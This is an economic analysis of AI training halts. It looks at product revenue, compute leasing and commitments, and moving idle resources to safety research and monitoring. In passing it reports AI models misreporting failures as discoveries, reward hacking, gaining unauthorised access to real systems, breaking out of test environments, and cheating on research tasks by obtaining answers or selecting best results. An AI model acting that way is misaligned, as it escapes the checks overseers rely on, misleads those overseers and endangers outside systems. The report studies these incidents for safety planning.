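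OpenAI launched agents called Dots in September 2026 for subscribers on its more expensive plans. On 2 December it opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month, as Fortune reported in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (December 2026). A Dot can browse the web, send email and buy things through the accounts its owner connects, without waiting for a request each time. Dots apply the same idea to consumers, since the connected accounts give the model both the information and the permission to act.

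OpenAI launched a major product, Dots, in the same month that it stopped tool-using training on its most capable models. This is good evidence that product launches can continue through a short halt. But a company can't build an agent with access to people's email and money in six days, so OpenAI must have planned Dots well before the September halt. Unless the halts brought the launch or the December expansion forward, the income from Dots is continuing income.

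### Work that waits for a better model

Some of an AI agent's work won't sell, however well engineers integrate the model. The Remote Labor Index, a benchmark from the Center for AI Safety and Scale Labs, tests agents on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. Human judges compare each result with a paid professional's work, and the score is the share of projects in which the agent's work is at least as good. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports the scores for models up to Fable 5, and Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026) reports the later ones.

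| Model | Projects done at least as well as a professional |
|---|---|
| Best agent when the index launched, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra | About 21% |
| Fable 5.2, at high effort | 41.3% |

A product can become worth buying once its score passes a certain threshold. Suppose a professional charges $500 for a project. An agent attempts it for $150, the most that the Center for AI Safety normally let Fable 5 spend, and a person checks the result for $50. If the work fails, the customer pays the professional as well. The customer breaks even when the agent succeeds 40% of the time. With Fable 5's success rate, the customer pays an average of $621, so hiring the professional from the start is cheaper. With Fable 5.2's rate, the average is $494, so the agent is just worth trying.

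Engineers can lower that threshold without a better model. If they cut the combined cost of the attempt and the check from $200 to $75, the agent breaks even at a success rate of 15%, which Fable 5 already exceeds. They can also raise the score by improving the scaffold. For GPT-5.5, Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, the testers used stronger scaffolds than in earlier rounds, including a second agent that criticized each result until the first had fixed it, so the scores overstate how much the models alone improved. Fable 5 still scored nearly twice as high as Opus 4.8 in the same round, though with three times the budget per project because its tokens cost more.

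Epoch AI, a research organization, found a similar gap when it tried to automate its own work. *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) reports that Epoch gave six models 11 tasks and scored their work against the standards it expects of employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best two models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average, but Epoch would still have rejected or revised the work on every task. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of its runs couldn't return an answer, then presented these failures as an important discovery about the models it was testing.

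Epoch had removed one task, making basic charts, because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates chart-making in its daily work. This is the clearest example of value that depended on a better model, because Epoch had always been willing to use AI for charts and started once the results were good enough.

In November, Hong (2026) tested newer models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and found that none met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Fable 5.2 reached 82%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's index of benchmark scores. Two Claude models did match a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas and settle for their first attempt. They also preferred their own output to better human work, which limits how much a developer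 can gain by having a model check its own work.

A model that can't do the whole job may still save a skilled person a lot of time. METR's pilot experiment *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) randomly assigned people to use either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 to make a training program run faster. With Fable 5, people achieved in about 4.4 hours what took eight hours with Opus 4.6. At $100 an hour, that would save about $360 worth of an engineer's time in a day, which explains why some customers pay for the newest model even though it still needs supervision.

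Customers' spending follows new releases closely. Lorica reports that models released in the six months before September 2026 brought in more than 80% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue. A developer that halted training for six months would have no models that new. But its revenue wouldn't necessarily fall by 80%, since many customers switched only because a better model was available. If Anthropic had released nothing, some would have stayed with its old models, and the loss would have depended on how many went to OpenAI instead.

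The need for better models also varies by field. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues argue in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (2026) that Fable 5.2 is already not worth its price for many tasks. Their benchmark concentrates on fields where they expect the best models to be most valuable, such as chip design, law and biology. A halted developer could keep selling routine office work to an insurer for some time, but it would become less competitive sooner with a chip designer.

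Even in those demanding fields, a better model doesn't always require new pretraining. Fable 5.2 may have used the same pretrained network as Fable 5.1. If so, a halt limited to pretraining would still allow improvements of this size for a while, but a halt to RL would interrupt them.

### What halted staff and computers can speed up

Most product income, like the income from Dots, would arrive even without a halt. Anthropic was signing up large customers and developing Cowork long before November. The halt's contribution is only what the people and machines it frees could add.

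In the insurer's project, more engineers could perhaps halve the eight weeks of connecting and testing, cutting the project from 26 weeks to 22. Suppose Anthropic moved 100 engineers to this work and they saved four weeks for each of 50 customers. If each customer then spent as much as Anthropic's average large one, the earlier starts would bring in about $8.4 million in total, before the cost of serving them. That is less than 0.1% of what Anthropic earns in six weeks at its October rate. Even if each customer spent $20 million a year, the gain would be under 1% of those six weeks' earnings.

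Improving a product that everyone uses could be worth much more. If the same engineers finished a feature four weeks early, and it raised all customers' spending by 2%, Anthropic would earn about $125 million more. However, people who join a software project late have to learn how it works, which takes up the time of colleagues who already know. In a six-week halt, they might leave just as they became useful. Researchers who plan pretraining runs also have different skills from engineers who build office software, and may know little about insurance.

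Computers left idle by the halt help even less at this stage. At list prices, running the insurer's agent on all 200 past applications costs $280, so a shortage of chips is unlikely to hold up the tests. Computing capacity matters more once thousands of customers use the agents every day.

The halts of 2026 probably produced little of this offset. Anthropic moved staff to safety and security work rather than products, and OpenAI needed engineers to rebuild its secure systems. Some of that work may help sell products later. For instance, OpenAI's new monitoring could reassure Dots customers who are nervous about letting software spend money.

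A longer halt would give staff time to learn new jobs and take several projects from the first meeting to daily use. They could also study a single industry well enough to build a product that many of its companies could use. But by the time those customers started paying, the developer's models would be older, and more of the work would go to rivals with better ones.

### Revenue growth on an unchanged model

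Better data could show how much a developer can earn from products alone. Anthropic could compare spending between customers who connected new systems and those who didn't, when both groups had used the same version of Opus for six months. Customers who invest in connections are probably already more enthusiastic about AI, so the comparison would need to account for that.

In a fairer test, the developer would choose at random which customers waiting for help get integration engineers now and which wait three months, and keep both groups on the same model. If spending rose by 40% in the first group and 10% in the second, the engineers would account for about 30 percentage points of the first group's growth. The developer would also have to allow for falling prices. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the price of a given level of AI performance is falling faster than prices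 did for any earlier transformative technology.

To work out the offset, the developer would also need to know how many of those engineers came from the halted training run and what they would otherwise have done. It could find most of this in staff assignments from before the halt.

Outsiders could separate the product's contribution from the model's more cheaply. The Center for AI Safety could rerun Opus 4.6 on the Remote Labor Index with the scaffold and budget it later gave Fable 5. If Opus 4.6's score rose from 4.2% to 12%, better software and a bigger budget would explain most of the improvement to Fable 5's 15.8%, and engineers could accomplish a lot during a halt. If the score stayed near 4%, most of the improvement came from the model.

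## Using or leasing the idle compute

Product work needs few extra chips, so a halted developer has to find another use for most of its idle compute. It can use the machines to serve more customers or lease them to another company. Switching them off saves little, because the developer usually owes rent on them either way.

### How much computing a halt frees

A final training run, which produces the version of a model that customers use, takes only a small part of the compute a developer uses in a year. Epoch AI estimated that in 2024 OpenAI spent about $1.8 billion on inference and $5 billion on compute for research and development (R&D). *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) attributes 9.6% of that $5 billion to the final runs of released models. Most of the rest went to running experiments, generating training data and training models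 that OpenAI never released. At two smaller Chinese developers, Z.ai and MiniMax, the shares were 12.3% and 22.6%. All three figures include post-training, so a halt to pretraining alone would free less.

Annual averages can mislead, though, because a training run uses many chips for only a few months. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-4.5 trained on 40,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips for 90 to 165 days, probably starting in May 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts OpenAI's total computing power at the equivalent of 103,000 H100s at the end of 2023 and 386,000 a year later. If OpenAI had about 200,000 in the middle of 2024, the run used 20% to 50% of them. Halting it in July would have freed far more computing power than the annual share suggests.

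More recent figures show how much a wider halt could free. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between R&D and inference in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic's compute costs came to 55% of its $16.3 billion revenue, according to Zinner (2026), in *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic*. That is about $9.0 billion. Kahn reports that serving customers cost $2.4 billion, which fits an 85% margin and leaves about 73% of the compute for everything else. (Kahn also gives $9.7 billion as the computing cost of R&D, but this exceeds the whole compute bill, so it probably includes other research expenses.)

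| What stops | Approximate share of the developer's compute | Based on |
|---|---|---|
| Final training runs, averaged over a year | 7% | OpenAI, 2024 |
| One large final run, while it is under way | 20% to 50% | GPT-4.5, 2024 |
| All R&D | 50% to 73% | OpenAI, 2025; Anthropic, first half of 2026 |

Anthropic's delay to pretraining is closest to the middle row. OpenAI's September halt probably idled more of its machines than halting one run would have, since it also stopped evaluations and staff use of the best models. In either case, few chips would have stood idle for long if researchers had other experiments waiting, though those experiments may be worth much less to the company than the halted run.

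### Turning a training cluster over to customers

Most AI chips can be used for both training and inference. The H100 is still widely used for both, according to the technology site Digital Citizen. But a model that runs fast on one maker's chips may run slowly on another's until engineers adapt the software. Anthropic uses chips from Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon, and its own software assigns each job to the machines that suit it. The company says in its prospectus that this took "years of significant investment to build" (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*). A developer without such software would need longer to move its customers onto a different kind of chip.

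Memory limits how many customers each chip can serve. Suppose a model has a trillion weights of one byte each, so one copy takes up 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes, so 16 of them can hold the model with 280 gigabytes left for the text that customers are working on. If each agent's task needs ten gigabytes, the group can handle 28 tasks at once. Sixteen H200s, a later version with 141 gigabytes each, could handle 125. A cluster with plenty of computing power but little memory is therefore worth less for serving customers than you would expect from its rent.

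Networking is rarely an obstacle when a training cluster switches to serving, because serving needs fast links only among the chips that share a copy of the model. The developer still pays for the cluster's other expensive links, though serving uses them little.

Developers often build training clusters far from cities, where they can get enough power, but an extra 2,000 kilometres of cable adds only about 20 milliseconds to a reply. Nobody would notice that delay in an hour-long agent task. Legal limits can be a bigger obstacle, because some customers require the developer to process their data in a particular country. The cluster also needs enough internet capacity for outside traffic, and security that keeps customers' requests away from unreleased models.

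If a developer needs a week to convert its machines and another to convert them back, it can serve customers for only four weeks of a six-week halt. A six-day halt like OpenAI's in September would end before the conversion was finished.

Machines that were running RL are easier to convert to serving customers than machines that were pretraining because, as Denain and Wu point out, much of RL is already inference. The cluster already runs many copies of the model, so engineers have less to change. The delay to OpenAI's largest RL run may therefore have freed machines better suited to serving customers than Anthropic's postponed pretraining did.

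### Customers waiting for capacity

The clearest sign of unmet demand came in September 2026, when OpenAI temporarily stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200-a-month ChatGPT Pro plan. It wanted to protect capacity for existing subscribers using its Astra models, according to Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*. Turning away 100,000 subscribers for a month would have cost it $20 million in subscription revenue.

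OpenAI had also paused some training runs at the time, but this evidently hadn't freed enough usable capacity to keep the plan open. The chips may have gone to other research or not been ready for customers. Demand could also have grown faster than OpenAI could add machines, since the company had just launched GPT-6 Astra.

The closure doesn't prove that more capacity would have been very profitable, because Pro subscribers pay a fixed price and the heaviest users may cost more to serve than they pay. OpenAI kept its cheaper plans and its pay-per-token service open. It seems to have closed the plan on which new customers were likely to use the most computing per dollar.

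Anthropic bought $5.0 billion of expensive short-term compute in the third quarter, which is stronger evidence that chips were worth paying for, whether for customers or for research. According to *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026), the company plans to replace such compute with cheaper long-term capacity. If a halt let it make that switch sooner, each idle machine would save it more than the machine's own rent.

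### Renting to someone else

A developer with more chips than its customers need could try to rent them out. The price of an H100 on a one-year contract rose from $1.70 an hour in October 2025 to $2.35 in March 2026, according to SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026). Digital Citizen later reported rents of close to $3 for the H100 and $5.50 to $5.80 for the newer B200. At $2.35 an hour, 100,000 H100s would bring in $39 million a week.

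The shortage gave owners of compute a strong bargaining position. Hourly capacity sold out early in 2026 because customers who had it refused to give it up. By the middle of the year, only a few specialist cloud companies still offered one-year rentals, and some wanted the whole contract paid in advance, according to SemiAnalysis (2026).

A block of chips available for only six weeks is harder to rent than these prices suggest. The tenant has to move its data in, set up its software and leave before the developer resumes training. A company planning a year-long project wouldn't want to do that, though one that needed to finish a batch of experiments might. The developer could probably find tenants faster by splitting the cluster into small pieces, but few of those tenants would pay extra for the cluster's fast links.

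The developer may also lack the right to rent the machines out. Epoch AI points out that OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use, so they would be subletting capacity leased from companies such as Microsoft and Amazon. Those companies have little reason to let a tenant compete with them for customers.

It may be simpler for the cloud company to take the capacity back and reduce the developer's bill. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all need compute for their own AI products and customers. But if the developer has to pay regardless, the cloud company doesn't have to reduce the bill, so it could keep most of the gain.

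A developer could lease the machines only for inference or for non-AI work such as weather simulations, so that the training doesn't just move to a rival. It would probably earn less, and it would need a way to check what the tenant was running.

### SpaceX as a landlord

SpaceX, which develops the Grok models, already rents computers to another AI developer. In May 2026 Anthropic announced that it would use all of Colossus 1, a SpaceX data centre in Tennessee that had more than 220,000 Nvidia chips. SpaceX expects to sign more such contracts while continuing to use its data centres for its own work, according to WIRED's *SpaceX IPO Filing Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $15 Billion a Year*.

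The terms with Anthropic have since changed, as Cape Fear Advisors (2026), in *Anthropic and SpaceX*, sets out from the two companies' filings.

| | June 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment at full capacity | $1.25 billion | About $3.1 billion |
| Total over the agreements | About $44 billion to $46 billion | Up to $120.5 billion |
| Earliest notice to cancel | After three months | After January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other |
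| Length of notice | 90 days | 90 days |

A developer can evidently earn a lot by renting chips to a rival. The June agreements covered about 325,000 chips, so Anthropic was to pay about $5.27 an hour per chip. That is more than twice the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year contract in March, though some of the chips were presumably newer models that cost more to rent. In the third quarter, SpaceX earned about $5.0 billion, more than a third of its revenue, from a single customer that Bloomberg identified as Anthropic.

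SpaceX told US regulators in June that, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers". It was explaining why it didn't have to publish the contracts, so it had a reason to make replacing Anthropic sound easy. Anthropic's decision to more than double its payments by October is better evidence that the chips were scarce.

A halted developer would struggle to copy this arrangement. SpaceX owns its machines, so it didn't need a cloud company's permission to rent them out. It could also commit them for months. Musk said SpaceX had asked for the short contract, presumably to keep the option of taking the chips back. Even so, 90 days' notice is longer than Anthropic's six-week delay, so a developer that rented out its cluster on those terms could not get it back in time to resume training unless it gave notice before the lease began. The terms would suit a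 halt of a year or more much better.

### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Renting out or reusing the chips matters so much because of how much Anthropic has committed to spend. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) puts the company's purchase and lease obligations, mostly for computing, at $900.9 billion. But KSL's *Anthropic's $518 billion AI buildout hinges largely on deals* gave a much smaller total in September, and other reports give different figures. The totals overlap, so they can't be added together.

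| Total | What it counts | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| At least $518 billion | Agreements with six partners in a confidential draft of the prospectus | KSL |
| At least $475 billion | Cloud purchases in the October prospectus; up to $750 billion with chip leases | Kahn |
| $542 billion to $567 billion | $417 billion for capacity starting in 2026 or 2027, and the rest for capacity starting between 2028 and 2031 | Forlini |
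| $630 billion | Seven contracts for cloud capacity and equipment leases | Tully |
| About $800 billion | Compute commitments to all the partners named in the October prospectus | Parekh |
| $895.4 billion | Commitments of every kind in the amendment of 2 November | Cape Fear Advisors |
| $900.9 billion | Purchase and lease obligations in the amendment of 10 November | EconoTimes |

Much of the difference comes from leases. Parekh lists about $161 billion for Google's chips, which Anthropic leases through the chip company Broadcom. Adding that to Kahn's $475 billion gives $636 billion, close to Tully's total for the seven contracts. Anthropic also kept signing and changing agreements. Its minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft were $252.5 billion in the confidential draft. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that they were $276.2 billion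 by 2 November.

Tully reports that 70% of the $630 billion, or $441 billion, is non-cancellable. A halt might save up to the other 30%, but most of that saving would come years later. According to Anthropic's amended prospectus, as quoted by Cape Fear Advisors, $213.8 billion of the $895.4 billion is conditional or open to termination. Of the $69.8 billion Anthropic expected to pay in the year after September 2026, only $4.3 billion, or about 6%, falls into that group.

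A short halt saves almost no rent, but two contract terms could save Anthropic a little. Anthropic pays the three large cloud companies only as they deliver capacity, so it doesn't owe them for a data centre that opens late. Its agreement with Google also sets a minimum spend for the period from April 2026 to July 2033, and Anthropic must pay any shortfall. Anthropic could spend less during a halt and more afterwards if the minimum applies to the whole period, but it would have much less room to do this if the minimum applies to each year.

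A long halt could save more, mainly if Anthropic ended its two agreements with SpaceX. It could leave one by early April 2027 and the other by the end of May, and would then stop paying about $3.1 billion a month. Halting one training run probably wouldn't free enough machines to replace all that capacity, but halting all R&D might. Anthropic is also leasing space in dedicated data centres before it commits to all the chips that will go into them, so it could postpone some chip orders in a long halt.

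EconoTimes reports that Amodei has said Anthropic plans its commitments around growth near the 10th percentile of its forecasts, so that it can pay its bills if demand is lower than expected. That makes a halt easier to survive but doesn't reduce the rent on the idle machines.

### Worked example: a week of idle compute

Anthropic spent $5.6 billion on compute in the second quarter of 2026, or about $431 million a week. Suppose that a fifth of it served a training run that Anthropic then halted. That would leave $86 million of compute idle each week. If Anthropic found other uses for 70% of it, and each use was worth what the compute cost, it would recover $60 million a week:

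$431 million × 0.20 × 0.70 × 1.00 = $60 million

The one-fifth share is at the bottom of the range for GPT-4.5's run, and the 70% is invented. The final number is what each dollar of reused compute is worth to Anthropic. It is 1.00 if, for example, the idle machines replace others that the company would have rented at the same price.

Anthropic would have paid the $86 million in rent even without the halt, so it isn't an additional cost of halting. Adding the $26 million that Anthropic doesn't recover to the sales lost through delay would count the same loss twice. That rent was wasted that week because the run was late, and the lost sales already measure the cost of the delay.

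The amounts grow with Anthropic's spending on compute. At the third quarter's $9.9 billion, the company would have $152 million of idle compute each week and recover $106 million. If it spends the $70.7 billion due under its contracts in the year after September 2026 evenly, the idle compute rises to $272 million a week and the recovery to $190 million. Each week of a future halt would therefore waste more money unless Anthropic can find uses for many more machines.

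Valuing the compute at cost may understate what the first machines Anthropic converts could earn. In the second quarter, Anthropic earned about $892 million a week. Suppose it was turning away customers who would have paid another 5%, or $45 million a week. If serving them cost 15 cents per dollar of revenue, it would take about $7 million of idle compute a week. Less than a tenth of the idle machines would then bring in three quarters of the $60 million, before any fees to cloud partners. Once those customers had enough capacity, Anthropic would have to find less valuable work for the remaining machines.

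### Weak demand and a halt by everyone

The next table keeps the second quarter's $86 million of idle compute and changes the other assumptions. In the slow-conversion case, Anthropic loses a week at each end of a six-week halt.

| Case | Average share reused | Value of each reused dollar | Recovered per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 70% | $1.00 | $60 million |
| Slow conversion | 47% | $1.00 | $40 million |
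| Weak demand | 30% | $1.00 | $26 million |
| Many developers halt and rents fall by half | 70% | $0.50 | $30 million |
| Many developers halt and demand is also weak | 30% | $0.50 | $13 million |

Demand for a developer's models is most likely to be weak if it halts alone for a long time, as its models age and customers move to rivals. Serving fewer customers would leave more machines idle, and the developer would have less use for those freed from training. It could still rent them out if its rivals needed chips, but that would help those rivals serve the customers it had lost.

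If many developers stopped training at once, they would free a large amount of computing capacity. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX together had the equivalent of 6.1 million H100s at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's median estimates. A fifth of that is 1.2 million, slightly more than Anthropic's capacity at the time.

The assumption that rents would fall by half is plausible. A price survey by IntuitionLabs shows that the H100's rental price fell 57%, from $6.62 an hour in late 2023 to $2.83 in February 2026, even while some sellers had no capacity left. That fall took more than two years, while newer chips were arriving, whereas a joint halt would release its capacity within days. But tenants would know that the developers wanted the capacity back, so rents on long contracts might fall less than weekly rents.

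Developers whose customers were waiting for capacity would lose less from the fall in rents, because they could use the chips themselves. OpenAI, for example, could have reopened its $200 plan. But if all the developers tried to sell inference on their extra capacity, the price of tokens would fall too, and each would earn less from existing customers as well as new ones.

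## Moving compute and staff to safety research

A halted developer can also put idle machines and staff to work on safety research. Customers don't pay for this directly, so it brings in no cash during the halt. But if the developer won't resume training until its safeguards are good enough, better safeguards let it resume sooner and lose fewer sales.

Safety research can also make the next model easier to sell. Amodei wrote in November that Anthropic's approach had led to "costly delays to both commercial release and internal deployment" (quoted in Johnson 2026, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*). Anthropic's misuse filters caused some of those delays, so a developer that improves its filters during a halt may avoid a second delay when the next model is ready. Mowshowitz, writing about OpenAI's summer halt, argues that AI companies have invested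 so little in alignment that the underinvestment now hurts their profits.

How much time the research can save depends on what will end the halt. OpenAI's largest RL run was on hold until there was evidence to restart it, with no date set, so faster research could bring the restart forward. Anthropic set a minimum of six weeks. Good results in December won't shorten that, but they could prevent an extension. If they cut the chance of a further six-week delay from 50% to 20%, they would save 1.8 weeks on average.

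### Safety work that needs chips

Testing for rare failures can use a lot of compute. If a model goes badly wrong in a fraction p of tasks, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent tests is (1 − p)^n, which falls to 5% when n is about 3/p. To be 95% confident that the model fails in fewer than one task in 10,000, a developer needs about 30,000 tests without a failure. At $8 of chip time per test, those tests would cost $240,000. For one task in a million, it would take three million tests and cost $24 million.

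Interpretability research, which studies a network's internal activity to explain its behaviour, also needs many chips. Researchers run the model on large amounts of text, record that activity, and often train a second network to find patterns in the recordings. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes one use. After the company's models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during hacking tests, its researchers examined the models' internal activity to find out whether the models had known the systems were real.

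Retraining can be expensive too. In February 2026, Anthropic discarded three days of reinforcement learning on Mythos Preview because the model had begun reward hacking, or finding ways to score well without doing the task properly. The company went back to a copy saved before the problem began, changed the training tasks and continued from there, so it had to pay for that part of the training twice.

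Anthropic later deliberately trained another model on 80 flawed tasks to see the effect. In simulations, the model tended to break out of its test environment and attack other systems. The same model before this training and several of Anthropic's public models didn't behave as badly. The experiment used training compute and produced nothing to sell, but it suggests that repairing flawed tasks before a large run can prevent serious trouble.

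A broad halt can also block safety research. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident in July, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with access to the internet. Until those runs resumed, its alignment researchers presumably couldn't study how the models behaved with such tools.

### Safety work that needs people and ideas

By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing RL tasks faster than it could check them. Software flagged the suspicious ones, but a person had to judge each case. In April the company froze all changes to its tasks for about a month, rebuilt its review process and flagged more than 10% of the tasks in use. It also found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings, which left flawed tasks in training. More chips would have let the software flag more tasks, but that would have lengthened the queue for human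 review.

Other work depends on ideas. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release audits hadn't warned it of misalignment as severe as its models showed in the hacking incidents. It has since added tests, including a hacking exercise with a configuration error and no permitted solution. Running the old tests ten times as often might not have helped, because somebody first had to think of putting a model in that situation.

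### How much compute safety research can absorb

AI agents can do some of the safety research that there aren't enough people to do. Blockchain.News' *Anthropic's AI Researchers Outperform Humans 4x on Alignment Task* reports an April 2026 experiment in which nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 looked for ways to train a strong model with a weaker one as its teacher. A strong model trained this way normally performs below its potential. Human researchers recovered 23% of the lost performance in seven days, and the agents recovered 97% in five. The agents worked for a total of 800 hours and used $18,000 of compute, or $22.50 an hour.

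In the earlier example, Anthropic had $86 million of idle compute a week. At $22.50 per agent hour, that would run about 22,700 agents around the clock, producing more research than any safety team could check. Suppose a person needs one hour to check 100 hours of an agent's work. A hundred people working 40 hours a week could then check 400,000 agent hours, which would cost $9 million, about a tenth of the idle compute. Experiments on the largest models cost more per hour, so the same people could put more chips to use. But for most kinds of research, the developer would probably run out of people to check the work while it still had idle compute.

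A later experiment came closer to the work a halted developer would need. Anthropic gave Claude Sonnet 5 an early version of the stronger Opus 4.8 that hadn't yet had most of its alignment training, and asked Sonnet to fix the model's faults. Sonnet tried more than 50 methods in 60 hours. The best method closed 65% of the gap between the early version's scores on alignment tests and perfect scores, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8.

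A developer could repeat that search 16 times, one after another, in a six-week halt. But the winning method needed only about 2,000 training examples, and Anthropic calculated that it was roughly 15,000 times as efficient as the company's usual procedure. If methods this efficient work in practice, alignment training will need less compute, and safety research may use fewer of the idle chips.

The result also has weaknesses that matter for resuming training. Anthropic didn't check whether the improvements survived extensive RL on other tasks, which a commercial model would normally receive. Some faults are too rare or too new to have a test. The agents also sometimes cheated, for instance by obtaining the test answers or selecting only their best results, and Anthropic found such attempts in 39 of about 1,600 records of their work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) also expects automated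 researchers to work on safety, but adds that people still set priorities and judge which results to pursue.

### What the companies moved

In November, Anthropic moved more than 100 technical staff from RL, pretraining and inference to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas reports that the company had already moved dozens of others from the same teams indefinitely in the preceding months. Those earlier moves would presumably have happened without the delay, so their results don't count as an offset. The pretraining staff had less to do once the run was postponed. The RL and inference staff could have continued improving existing models, so Anthropic probably gave up more by moving them.

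Anthropic made an earlier transfer in April, when it began a company-wide security effort that took about 150 product engineers and some pretraining and RL researchers off their usual work. Product teams stopped developing most new features. Each team had to meet strict criteria before going back, and most had returned by early summer, roughly two or three months later. If the November transfers last as long, many of the staff will still be away when pretraining starts in January.

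In an August interview quoted by Mowshowitz, OpenAI's Altman said the company had "shifted a lot of compute" to alignment research and its new monitoring systems, but he gave no amount. The published figure for monitoring is about 20% of the compute used for the inference it covers. Heath (2026), in *Will Anthropic slow down?*, points out that this isn't 20% of all OpenAI's internal inference, though it is still a substantial expense. OpenAI won't pass the cost on to customers and hasn't disclosed how much of its compute it monitors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. For a developer that spends $100 million a week on research compute, monitoring would cost $8 million a week if the monitored inference made up 40% of that spending, and $2 million if it made up 10%.

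Monitoring uses few idle chips during a halt because there is less to monitor. Most of the compute for monitoring is needed after training resumes. If inference makes up 70% of an RL run's compute, monitoring all of that inference adds 14% to the total. A run that would have taken 10 weeks would take 11.4 weeks on the same machines.

### OpenAI's promise of 2023

In mid-2023 OpenAI set up a "Superalignment" team to work out how to control AI far more capable than people, and committed 20% of the compute it had secured by then to the team's work over four years. About six people familiar with that work told Fortune (2024) that the team got much less, from a general budget that OpenAI reassessed every quarter. According to a later Tech Brew summary, The New Yorker reported that the team's actual share was about 1% to 2%, on the oldest hardware.

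The promise was also vague. One person told Fortune that the company never set clear rules for calculating the 20%, so the team didn't know, for example, whether the figure applied to each year. Basing the promise on compute already secured made a large difference because OpenAI was growing fast. By Epoch AI's estimates, a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had at the end of 2023 was only about 5% of what it had a year later.

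This history is a reason to be cautious about Altman's August statement. To check a claim like that, outsiders would need to know how many chip hours safety teams used before and during the halt, and on what type of chip.

### What a saved week is worth

The financial value of moving compute to safety research is:

value = weeks saved × weekly net cost of the halt − customer earnings given up

The weekly net cost is the cost after subtracting the offsets the developer would have had from using the compute commercially. The earnings given up are what customers would have paid for the same compute during the remaining weeks of the halt.

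The hypothetical developer in the first section lost $80 million in later sales through a two-month halt and recovered $15 million by using its idle machines. Over eight weeks, that is a loss of $10 million a week with about $1.9 million recovered, or a net loss of about $8.1 million a week. If the developer instead gives all the idle machines to safety research and resumes two weeks early, it avoids $16.3 million in net losses but gives up $11.3 million from customers over the other six weeks. It comes out $5 million ahead.

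The next table varies the share of idle compute that the developer moves and the time it saves. All the figures are invented.

| Idle compute moved to safety | Weeks saved | Value of weeks saved | Customer earnings given up | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 2 | $16.3 million | $11.3 million | Gain of $5.0 million |
| All | 1 | $8.1 million | $13.1 million | Loss of $5.0 million |
| One fifth | 2 | $16.3 million | $2.3 million | Gain of $14.0 million |
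| One fifth | 1 | $8.1 million | $2.6 million | Gain of $5.5 million |
| One fifth | 0 | None | $3.0 million | Loss of $3.0 million |

A developer that moves all its idle compute to safety research has to save a week and a half to break even, or about two and a half days if it moves only a fifth. The cost may be lower still if the developer serves waiting customers first and uses only the remaining, less profitable machines for safety.

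Staff are harder to value. The formula covers only compute, so the developer also has to subtract what the staff it moved would have earned elsewhere. If they would have finished a feature that every customer uses, they could have earned more than the machines. But much of the safety research is short of people, so moving machines alone may not save any time.

The hypothetical developer also has an incentive to lower its safety standards, because under this formula it gains about $8 million for each week that it resumes training early, whether or not its models have become safer. If it alone decides when the evidence is good enough, outsiders can't easily tell whether the models became safer or the standards dropped.

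### Whether extra time makes AI safer

Amodei thinks that extra time has become useful only recently. In September, he compared slowing down in 2023 to studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria, because the models of the time couldn't act coherently as agents or deceive people to any significant degree. Anthropic's research suggests that this has changed. Its experiment with 80 flawed tasks needed a model that could carry out a long series of harmful actions, and Sonnet's search for better alignment methods needed an agent that could do research.

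The AI Futures Project expects the problem to take many years and thinks the year or two Amodei hopes to gain is far too short. The two sides are partly discussing different problems. Anthropic's experiments dealt with faults researchers can already measure in current models, while Lifland is concerned with AI so capable that people may not recognise its faults. Anthropic's audits missed severe misalignment even in its current models, which is a good reason to doubt that a year or two would be enough for much stronger ones.

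In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, apart from their economic and social effects, but considers even Anthropic's best practices "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), calls for both stronger safeguards and international coordination.

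A developer can save money through safety research even if the AI Futures Project is right. To restart one training run, it only has to meet the standard it set for that run, which might mean repairing its training tasks and securing its systems. Six weeks could be enough. If the standard were high confidence that superintelligence would be safe, the halt would last for years, and many customers would leave before the research could end it.

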